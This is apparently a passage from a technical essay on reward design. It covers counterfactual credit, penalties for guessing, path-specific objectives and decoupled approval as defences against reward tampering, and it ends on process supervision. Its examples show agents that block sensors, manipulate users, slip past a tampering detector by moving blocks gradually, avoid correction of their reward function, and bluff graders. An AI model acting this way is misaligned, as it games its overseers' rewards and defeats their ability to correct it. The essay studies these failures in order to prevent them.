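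The result also depends heavily on the baseline policy. Li and colleagues show this with DoorKey, a small grid in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. If the baseline acts randomly, all 13 steps of the best route get credit, in similar amounts until the door opens and in smaller amounts afterwards. If the baseline walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because the baseline would have taken them too. The designer, who earlier had to choose the alternative to a push, now has to choose a baseline policy. During training, Li and colleagues use the agent's own current policy as the baseline.

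The replay holds chance fixed only where the state and action match the record. Li and colleagues justify this by assuming that the random factors behind different states and actions are independent. The assumption doesn't restrict which tasks the method covers, since every task has a causal model of this kind with the same best policy, but it can change how much credit an action gets in a single attempt. For example, the robot pushed the block when the floor was tilted, so the block would have arrived anyway. If the tilt is part of the recorded state, the replay keeps it, and the push earns no credit compared with idling. If the tilt is hidden, replacing the push means drawing a new floor, which is tilted only 10% of the time, so the push earns 0.9 on average.

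### The SkillLuck test

Li and colleagues' main test, SkillLuck, has 100 steps with two possible actions at each. The first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin flip determines the reward, whatever the agent does. The actions in between have no effect.

We can calculate the credits by hand if we leave out the ineffective steps and the discounting. Suppose the agent chooses at random both times, and the coin lands before the last action. In one attempt the agent takes the skill branch, chooses the right last action and earns 1.

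- Replacing the first action keeps the agent on the skill branch half the time, for a return of 1, and otherwise sends it to the coin, worth 0.5. The average is 0.75, so the contribution is 0.25.
- Replacing the last action gives an average of 0.5, so the contribution is 0.5.
- Replacing both also gives an average of 0.5, so their joint contribution is 0.5.

The first action's credit is ½ × 0.25 + ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.125. The last action's credit is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.375. The same calculation for the other attempts gives this table:

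| Attempt | Return | Credit for the first action | Credit for the last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right last action | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Skill branch, wrong last action | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Luck branch, coin wins | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, coin loses | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

Shapley credit and the ordinary advantage both correctly give no credit to the last action on the luck branch. But the ordinary advantage also gives the first action 0 on both branches, because a random agent earns 0.5 on average on either. Shapley credit gives the first action 0.125 for a skilful win and, averaged over the coin, 0 for taking the luck branch. A single lucky win still gives the first action twice as much credit as a skilful win, and only an equally unlucky loss offsets this.

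Li and colleagues built these credits into PPO, a widely used training method, and added a memory that replays the highest-credit parts of past attempts. They compared the result with ordinary PPO, REINFORCE and eight earlier versions of credit assignment. A run counted as a success if, for 200 attempts in a row, the agent chose the best action with more than 90% probability wherever the choice mattered.

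In SkillLuck without added noise, several older methods did as well as Li and colleagues' method or better. Hindsight credit assignment failed because both branches end with the same observation, so the final state is no evidence of which branch the agent took. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method beat all the others, and PPO and REINFORCE failed. In a task with larger noise where only the first of 100 actions mattered, their method succeeded in every run, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%.

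Another test, the Combinatorial Lock, requires the right action at every step, and each step also offers a shortcut that ends the attempt and gives about half the final reward. Every run started with one perfect attempt in memory. The competing methods had all failed by the time the lock was 15 steps long. The new method kept working on longer locks, though less well on the longest, and only with the special memory. It needed 16 replays for each real attempt, so it learned from fewer attempts but did not save simulated steps overall.

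These are toy tasks, and Li and colleagues leave video games and simulated robots to future work. Even DoorKey has only 400 states, and for it they calculated credits along one good route without training an agent. Their method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

### Why a reliable cheat keeps its credit

Training optimises expected return, so luck usually slows learning without changing which behaviour is best. In a hard task, slow learning can look like complete failure, as it did for PPO in SkillLuck. Better credit assignment fixes this by removing noise from the updates while keeping the best policy the same.

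Li and colleagues present a theorem that an agent trained on their credits has the same best policy as one trained on the original reward. The theorem concerns the average update, not the total credit. When the baseline is the agent's own policy, replacing every action just produces another typical attempt, so the total credit averages zero for good and bad policies alike. For each state, an action's average credit equals its advantage multiplied by a positive factor, which is the same for every action available there. The factor reflects how often the replay is still in that state when it reaches the action. Li and colleagues leave it out and say that the average updates are exactly equal, which is too strong when an attempt has several steps. But multiplying by a shared positive factor doesn't change how the actions in a state rank, so their conclusion holds at least where the policy can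 treat each state separately.

This kind of credit therefore cannot rule out a reliable unintended route. If blocking the camera yields the most reward before the redistribution, it also does afterward.

Suppose the robot pushes the block half the time and blocks the camera half the time. Pushing succeeds in 80% of attempts, and blocking the camera always produces a report of success. The robot takes only one action per attempt, so that action's credit is the reward minus the average reward after replacing the action.

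| What the robot did | Reward | Average reward after replacement | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the block onto the square | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pushed and missed | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Blocked the camera | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The intended push earns nothing, because blocking the camera would also have earned the reward. Averaged over hits and misses, pushing gets −0.1 and blocking gets 0.1, so training moves the robot towards blocking. Changing the baseline to idling, which succeeds 10% of the time, doesn't help, because pushing then gets 0.7 on average and blocking gets 0.9.

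The causal analysis is correct here, since the robot did cause the camera's report, and obstructing the camera caused it more reliably than pushing did. More accurate credit would probably make the problem appear sooner. In the Combinatorial Lock, one good attempt in memory was enough to start learning, and one accidental obstruction of the camera early in training could likewise start a robot learning to obstruct it. To prevent this, the designer needs an objective that changes which policy is best, such as one that ignores effects on the reward that bypass the block.

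The credit for the fluke averages out if it was a one-off slip, but not if hitting the shelf works reliably. The robot with the cancelling errors also keeps its credit, as long as the errors do no harm at the distances of the training squares.

Economists have studied a similar problem in pay. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström showed that an ideal contract should use any measure that reveals something about a worker's effort beyond what the result already reveals, which is called the *informativeness principle*. An oil executive's bonus, for example, should allow for the price of oil, which helps to show how much of the profit was the executive's doing. *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, found that American companies often did not do this. Chief executives' pay rose about as much with profits due to luck as with profits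 in general, though less so in companies with a large shareholder on the board. Holmström's reason for removing luck is that people want compensation for bearing risk, which does not apply to an agent trained on expected return. Adjusting for the oil price also would not stop an executive from inflating the accounts, just as crediting a robot's actions more accurately does not stop it from blocking a camera.

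### When a lucky guess pays

Luck does change the best policy when the honest alternative gets no reward. Suppose a language model doesn't know the answer to a question, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Admitting ignorance gets 0, while a guess with probability p of being right gets p on average. Guessing is therefore better even if the question is about a stranger's birthday and p is 1 in 365. Counterfactual credit would not help, because a right guess scores 1 more than "I don't know" and a wrong guess scores the same.

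The July agents given impossible security tasks were in a similar position. Reporting that a task had no solution would have earned them nothing, so any other approach with some chance of passing had a higher expected score.

The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. With a penalty c for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, guessing pays only if

p − (1 − p) × c > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

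A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above a 50% chance of being right, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. To set the threshold at t, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer and stating the threshold in the instructions. (For a threshold of 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper argues that this keeps language models permanently in the position of students who bluff in exams.

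An experiment on training supports their argument. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained small language models to answer factual questions under two rewards. One gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an admission of ignorance. The other gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an admission of ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 50%. These are the averages over four sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B, which had to answer from memory:

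| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Abstaining costs as much as a wrong answer | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Abstaining costs nothing | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Under the first reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether. Compared with the first, the second reward cut wrong answers by about two thirds and right answers by 5.7 percentage points. Some of those lost right answers were presumably lucky guesses.

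A penalty can also teach a model to give up too soon. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer can make a model abstain constantly early in training. The training method compares several answers to the same question. While the model is still weak, those answers are often all either wrong or abstentions, so abstaining scores best. The robot that can't yet push well settles on idling for the same reason.

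The designer can also reward abstention. If abstaining earns a and a wrong answer loses c, guessing has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right, p, is greater than (a + c) / (1 + c). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate values of a reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave expressing uncertainty the same reward as a right answer. With a = 1 the threshold is 100%, so a model could maximise this reward by abstaining every time. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions in one test and 27.5% in another. The paper's explanation is that training raised the reward while changing the model's existing behaviour as little as possible, so the model kept the answers it was confident about. If so, the model's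 original behaviour, rather than the reward, kept it from always abstaining.

Another approach lets the model guess but requires it to output a confidence level with its answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines the reward for correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model is right with probability p, it maximises its expected reward by giving p as its confidence. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², so a wild guess still earns slightly more than zero on average, but the model is rewarded for giving it a low confidence.

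Without such training, the labels are poor. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, too small a difference for a reader to pick out the guesses.

Some tests now deduct points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. When it came out, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Results have improved a great deal since.

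A model can still get the best score without much restraint. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, with a net score of 67 and 79% right answers. That implies about 12% wrong answers, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. The lowest such share for any model is 4%. Some of Fable's wrong answers may not have been knowing guesses, since a model can be sure of something false.

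In all these formulas, p is, strictly speaking, the chance that the grader *marks* an answer right. Kalai and colleagues note that language models grade several benchmarks and may sometimes accept a bluff. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right and the grader accepts 30% of its wrong answers. Its chance of being marked right is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%, so guessing still raises its expected score under a penalty meant to deter guesses with less than a 50% chance of being right.

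## Removing the reward for results reached by a forbidden causal path

Better credit assignment doesn't reduce the reward an agent gets for obstructing the camera. To remove that reward, a designer has to credit an action only for effects on the reward that pass through the block. This requires a map of the routes from action to reward and a way to calculate how much of an effect follows each route.

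### Which variables an agent gains by controlling

A *causal influence diagram* is a map of this kind. It shows a structural causal model with an agent in it, using a square for each decision, a diamond for each quantity the agent maximises and a circle for everything else. A solid arrow means that one variable may directly affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the variable when it decides. Researchers still use these diagrams. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states its problem in them. For the robot, two paths lead from the action to the reward:

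action → block's position → camera's report → reward

action → camera's view → camera's report → reward

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to more reward. Suppose the agent follows its best policy, but we change only that variable, giving it the value it would have had after some other action. If this can change the expected reward, the incentive exists. Calculating this requires the model's equations, but the diagram alone shows whether the incentive is possible. In a diagram with one decision, it is possible if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through the variable to the reward.

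The block's position and the camera's view both lie on such a path. The designer wants the robot to control only the block's position, but the test cannot distinguish between wanted and unwanted control. As Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an arrow means that one variable can depend on another, not that it does, so a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but cannot prove that one is present. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues use the test to prove that their training method gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards.

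The test also shows why a better-informed judge does not solve the problem. Suppose an AI assistant advises the person who rates an agent's work. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that the person's preferences still lie on the path from the agent's behaviour to the rating. The agent therefore still has an incentive to manipulate the person, and now also to deceive the assistant.

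### What the agent was aiming at

A control incentive concerns what an agent could gain, while intention concerns what a particular agent was trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants intending to make them grow, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

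Their main example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him and lighting the fire is worth −1, so burning the garage is worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the insurer were certain to pay without a fire, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so Bob intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed without a fire, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

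They also discuss a version of Chisholm's case in which a nephew loses control of his car out of nervousness and runs over a pedestrian, not knowing it is his uncle. The definition uses a causal model of the agent's beliefs, and in the nephew's model the pedestrian and the uncle are two people. Making the pedestrian's death certain would not have changed what the nephew wanted to do, so he did not intend the death.

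The full definition allows for several reasons at once. Someone might give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, when no one of these would be enough alone. It also allows for an outcome that the agent intends in some circumstances and not in others. It compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′, and requires that

E[ U under π ] ≤ E[ U under π′, with outcomes Y fixed in circumstances W ]

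Here U is the agent's utility, and "fixed" means set to the values that π would have produced. No smaller set of outcomes or circumstances may satisfy the condition. This requirement excludes side effects, such as the charity's newsletter, and pure luck. For example, if a viewer falls asleep with a video app running, the app's recommender scores highly on watch time but did not intend to, because the viewer would have "watched" whatever it recommended.

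Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome, in Halpern's sense, within the agent's own model. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision through the outcome to its utility, which is the same graphical test as for a control incentive.

Few trained systems have a causal model that anyone can read, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. One agent kept running to the end even when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so it had not been trying to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places,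 did change its route.

They then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. This suggests its first answer aimed at getting him help. In another trial, the researchers told the model to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word, but kept trying when the user said "apple".

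The test went wrong in one trial. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the result means that the model had been trying to teach him. More likely, the added sentence, which was meant only to hold an outcome fixed, also revealed what the text was about or made the model weigh harmlessness more heavily. The test matches the definition exactly only for an agent that responds optimally to every change, and nobody knows how close language models come to that.

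The definition identifies what an agent was aiming at, but not whether the outcome came about in the intended way. The gunman in Davidson's example would have had no reason to shoot if the victim had been certain to die anyway, so he shot with the intention of killing. This is true whether the bullet or the pigs killed the man. Similarly, the robot whose arm slipped and the robot with the cancelling errors were both aiming to get the block onto the square. Ward and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of whether an action is itself intentional, and with it most of the problem of deviant chains.

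The definition is more useful for the blocked camera. If the lens were certain to be covered anyway, the robot would do just as well by idling, so by this definition it intended to cover the lens. A designer could look for such intentions afterwards and withhold the reward, but it would be better if the robot had no reason to form them.

### Measuring part of an effect

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first published in 2001, supplies the necessary mathematics. Pearl considers a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it caused no headaches.

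One approach is to give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare those who get the drug with those who do not. This measures the *controlled direct effect*. It does not answer the manufacturer's question, because patients also take aspirin for other reasons, in differing amounts. The *natural direct effect* instead keeps each patient at the dose he would have taken without the drug:

NDE = E[ Y(x, Z(x\*)) ] − E[ Y(x\*) ]

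Y is recovery, x is treatment, x\* is no treatment, and Z(x\*) is the amount of aspirin the patient would take if untreated. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when treated, and the drug might work for him only in combination with aspirin. Treatment would cure him, but its natural direct effect would be zero, because he takes no aspirin when untreated and the drug does nothing without it. If his aspirin dose were fixed at one tablet, the controlled direct effect would be a cure.

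Pearl finds the same idea in American discrimination law. A federal appeals court wrote that the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same".

A *path-specific effect* extends this to any choice of paths. In each equation of the model, inputs that arrive along a forbidden arrow keep the values they would have had under the default action, and all other inputs respond to the action taken.

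### Scoring an action as if the camera had been left alone

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this measure into an objective an agent can maximise. The designer first marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few designers would want to write down which beliefs to reward. The system that computes the reward is another, because it may no longer penalise tampering once an agent has altered it.

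The score of an action a is then

score(a) = U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action and Z(ā) is the delicate part as it would have developed after the default. A simulator can compute this in three steps:

1. It runs the default action and records what happens to the delicate part.
2. It runs the actual action with the same random factors, but substitutes the recorded values wherever the delicate part has an influence.
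3. It pays the reward that results from this mixture.

In the robot example, the camera's view is the delicate part and the default is to idle, which leaves the view clear. As before, the block reaches the square in 80% of attempts if the robot pushes it and in 10% if it does not.

| Action | Average reward from the camera | Average score with the view as idling leaves it | Gain over idling |
|---|---|---|---|
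| Push the block | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Block the camera | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Idle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

When counterfactual credit used idling as its baseline, blocking the camera earned 0.9 and pushing earned 0.7. Now blocking earns nothing, and pushing is the best policy. The designer also doesn't have to list every trick. Covering the lens, turning the camera round and holding up a photograph of a block all work through the camera's view, so none of them earns a reward. Tampering with the cable would use a different path, which she would have to forbid separately.

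However, to score an attempt in which the robot covered the lens, the designer must know what a clear camera would have shown. A simulator can generate that image. In a laboratory, she would need a second camera that the robot could not reach, and she could then base the reward directly on that camera's images. The method is therefore most useful when training takes place in simulation, or when the delicate part is something like a person's beliefs, where even a better measurement would not let her determine what to reward.

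Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this behaviour with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If the person's position is treated as delicate and the score is calculated as if that position stayed at its current value, pushing the person does not open the short route in that calculation, so the agent takes the long one.

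If the person is already in the river, though, the agent takes the short way. They consider this flexibility an advantage. When they made the agent choose at random 10% of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then used the cleared path, earning 1.43 on average. The same flexibility is less welcome in the camera example, because the objective removes the robot's incentive to obstruct the camera but still lets it exploit an existing obstruction. If a leaf lands on the lens and triggers a false report of success, the view stays obstructed under the default too, so every action scores 1 and the robot has no reason to push.

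### A test with a recommender system

The main experiment uses a simulation by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, in which neural networks recommend articles to users. There are 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and a recommender gets a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click come back more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Training lasts 2,000 steps. Every 10 steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst, which favours recommenders that have made their users' tastes more predictable.

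Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated the users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, on the grounds that a good service may fairly try to keep its customers. They changed the score that decides which recommenders survive, and tried three substitutes for the actual preferences:

- the preferences users had at the start;
- the preferences they would have had after random recommendations;
- the preferences that follow from a simple rule, under which each user's favourite topic grows slightly more attractive at every step.

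Over 100 runs, all three reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The second did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

The drift did not stop, because even random recommendations changed what users liked. An accurate recommender also keeps showing people the same topics, which shifts their tastes even though the recommender has no incentive to shift them. The users in this simulation lacked what Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call *stability*. A delicate part is stable if behaviour that does not aim at it is unlikely to damage it. The researchers compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. They regard stability as hard to prove for any real system.

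### Earlier designs with the same structure

Several methods for preventing reward tampering are special cases of this objective. Each replaces the actual value of something the agent could corrupt with a value the agent's action cannot affect.

| Design | Delicate part | What replaces its actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function | The version in force when the agent chooses |
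| Counterfactual reward learning | The reward function the agent is learning | The one it would have learned under a default policy |
| Decoupled approval | The feedback mechanism | Its state after a separate action from the same policy |

Everitt and colleagues analyse the first design in a small grid where an agent should deliver diamonds. The agent's initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects this, but two special squares let the agent change the rewards itself. An ordinary agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then delivers both. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent evaluates future states by the function it has now, so it gains nothing from a later function that gives higher rewards.

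The agent's next actions depend on how it plans. If it predicts that a corrected function would change its later actions, it has a reason to protect the present function, so it avoids the user and keeps delivering rocks. If it plans as though it will keep pursuing the present function whatever happens, it neither avoids the user nor touches the special squares. It then receives the correction along the way and delivers diamonds.

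The blocked camera is a different form of tampering because the reward function is intact but receives false information. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that sticks pictures of diamonds to its own lens. One of their remedies is to compute the reward from the agent's belief about where the diamonds are instead of from the image. An agent that has just stuck a picture to its lens can predict what it would see without the picture, so the trick need not change its belief. The remedy works only if the reward function interprets the agent's internal state correctly and the observations sometimes reveal real progress. These results are theoretical, and Everitt and colleagues leave building and testing practical algorithms to later work.

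*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses an envelope to explain the danger with an agent that is still learning what to value. If the agent is told to maximise the reward that someone *will* write in the envelope, it can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on.

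They tested this in a grid where an agent is meant to ask a parent whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1. Each move subtracts 0.1. In one version both parents would answer "doctor". The ordinary learner avoided asking, which left the question unsettled, and pursued the banker reward. Its apparent expected reward was 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1. The counterfactual learner earned 0.9 as a doctor. Its default policy was to ask the mother, so the designers had in effect decided beforehand that her answer counted. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, an agent can almost certainly steer it.

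The third design has the best experimental support. When an overseer rates each action after the agent takes it, an action that tampers with the ratings can raise its own rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent performs one, the overseer rates the other, and training uses only that rating.

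Suppose the robot pushes half the time and blocks the camera half the time. The overseer rates pushing 1 and blocking 0, but blocking adds 5 to whatever rating the system is recording at that moment. If the overseer rates the action performed, blocking gets 5 and pushing gets 1. If the rated action is instead chosen independently of the one performed, either rating has a 50% chance of getting the extra 5, so blocking averages 2.5 and pushing 3.5. The shared 2.5 cancels out of the average update for the same reason a baseline does.

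Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated room where an agent collects apples. The simulator stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards plus a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
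| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from approval alone. These agents maximised only the immediate rating, so they had no incentive to seek out the blocks, though they did tamper with blocks they met on the way. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. In a second version with a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

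The detector's failure matters for any reward that depends on catching bad behaviour. The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. The agent that trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The theory behind decoupled approval assumes that tampering raises the rating of every action equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails when an agent persuades its overseer that persuasion is admirable, because this raises the rating of persuasion more than the ratings of other actions. The experiment also gave the agents an unusually good overseer, a network already trained on the true rewards.

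### Who draws the diagram

All these guarantees depend on the diagram being right. If the robot can make the camera register success by pulling out its cable, a diagram that omits the cable does not prevent this, however carefully the designer has treated the lens. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three sources for a diagram: a standard template, prior knowledge, and an algorithm that learns the structure from data.

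Language models could also draw the causal diagram. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has an agent construct a causal influence diagram of its task before it acts, then refine it as it learns more. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues against letting language models supply the arrows, because an arrow may then reflect associations in text or an invented mechanism instead of data. If the diagram determines a reward, another objection is that training would favour an agent that left out the arrows it could exploit.

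Even with a correct diagram, experiments usually can't measure the effect. In Pearl's example, nobody can observe how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken without the treatment. The problem gets worse with several time steps. For example, the position of the robot's arm after its first movement affects both the camera's view and the block. Calculating the score requires the arm's actual position to work out what happens to the block, and the position it would have had after idling to work out what happens to the view, but a single attempt can't provide both. A simulator can run the two cases with the same random factors, but without one, a designer has to approximate. A poor approximation may reward the wrong actions, but the agent has no incentive to control the delicate part as long as the substituted value does not depend on the agent's action.

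The choice of default matters too. If the default were covering the lens, every action would score 1. A default chosen at random from pushing, blocking and idling would cover the lens a third of the time. Pushing would still score highest, at about 0.87 compared with 0.4 for the other two actions, but its lead would shrink from 0.7 to about 0.47.

The objective also doesn't protect the delicate part from accidents. A robot that knocks the camera over while pushing the block gets the same score as one that pushes carefully, because the calculation assumes a clear view in both cases. A designer could add a penalty for changing the delicate part, but Ward, Everitt and colleagues warn that such a penalty gives agents a reason to prevent change from any source, whereas agents with path-specific objectives "don't try to influence" the delicate part. A recommender with such a penalty might discourage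 its users from developing new interests.

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) objects to the aim of eliminating instrumental goals. It argues that pursuing some of them is part of what makes a complex system goal-directed, so designers should keep them within acceptable bounds, for instance by restricting the available actions or shortening the planning horizon. This is a fair objection to removing all instrumental goals, since moving the block is itself one for a robot whose goal is a good report from the camera. It applies less to path-specific objectives, which remove only the incentive on one named variable.

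The need to name the variable also limits the method in the case of the fluke. A designer could mark the box on the shelf as delicate. A slip that knocks it down would then earn nothing, because under the default the box stays where it is. But she would have to think beforehand of the shelf and everything else in the room that might push a block. Permitting only the direct path from the gripper to the block would rule out pushing with a stick, as the filter for direct influence did.

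The robot with the cancelling errors reaches the reward by the path the designer wants. Its mistakes come before the action, where the diagram starts, so there is no arrow to remove. To penalise the mistakes, the designer would have to represent the steps of the calculation as separate variables and score those.

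## Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

A reward can penalise the robot's cancelling errors only if there is some record of the robot's calculation. Language models usually produce such a record, since they write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *reasoning trace* or *chain of thought*, and a reward can depend on it.

*Outcome supervision* scores only the final answer:

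R_outcome = 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0

*Process supervision* scores the steps. A simple version is

R_process = number of correct steps / number of steps

Suppose the square is 50 centimetres away. In its calculation, the robot writes that the square is 60 centimetres away, that it must subtract 10 for an offset, and that the block therefore has to travel 50 centimetres. Only the last of these three statements is true, so the outcome reward is 1 and the process reward is 1/3.

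The second formula doesn't specify what decides whether a step is correct. It could be a person, a program that looks up the truth, or another language model trained as a *step judge* (researchers usually call this a "process reward model").

### Right answers from wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. It used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? A model trained only on final answers calculated that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", but still reached the right answer, 12.

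Human annotators looked for such mistakes only among the right answers, since a simple check catches the wrong ones. A model trained on final answers and a model trained to imitate human solutions got nearly the same share of problems wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But 19.8% of the first model's right answers contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These figures are rough, since the 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if two annotators had to agree on a fault and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

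Uesato and colleagues used a step judge to choose among many attempted solutions and then to guide further training, which brought the share of right answers with a faulty step below 4%. A judge trained only on whether the final answer was right did as well as one trained on human labels for each step. Its verdicts matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may apply only to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

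*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and found process supervision significantly better than outcome supervision. It noted that outcome labels count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, which teaches a judge to accept such solutions. A judge trained on 800,000 labels for individual steps picked the best of many solutions to each problem, and its picks were correct for 78% of a representative set of problems from the MATH benchmark. The model that produced the solutions had never trained against the judge, so the experiment did not test how well the judge would hold up as a training reward.

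Outcome rewards spread anyway because they take little effort to provide. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that these rewards took language models from poor to near-perfect results in contests such as the AIME within a year, though models trained this way still often write invalid proofs. Step judges have also spread to science and medicine, and *BioPRM* (2026) extends them to laboratory protocols. But *PRO-Step* (2026) finds that research is still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct.

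Because human labels are expensive, many researchers now estimate them instead. They take an unfinished solution, let a model complete it many times, and score the latest step by how often the completions reach the right answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues object in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a step can lead to a right answer without being correct.

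In the robot's case, this method gives a false measurement a high score. The robot writes that the square is 60 centimetres away, subtracts 10, as it always does, and succeeds by pushing the block 50 centimetres. If someone replaced the 60 with the true figure of 50, the robot would still subtract 10 and push the block only 40 centimetres, so the true measurement would get a low score.

### Checking each claim against a chess engine

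Chess avoids this problem because a strong chess program can evaluate every position independently of the model's own habits. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses chess to test *verifiable process supervision*, in which a program checks the individual claims in a trace. The model has to find the best move in a given position, and it is trained in two stages.

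1. The model imitates 10,000 synthetic analyses in a fixed format. Each compares three candidate moves and states, for each move, facts such as what it captures, how play would probably continue and how likely the player then is to win.
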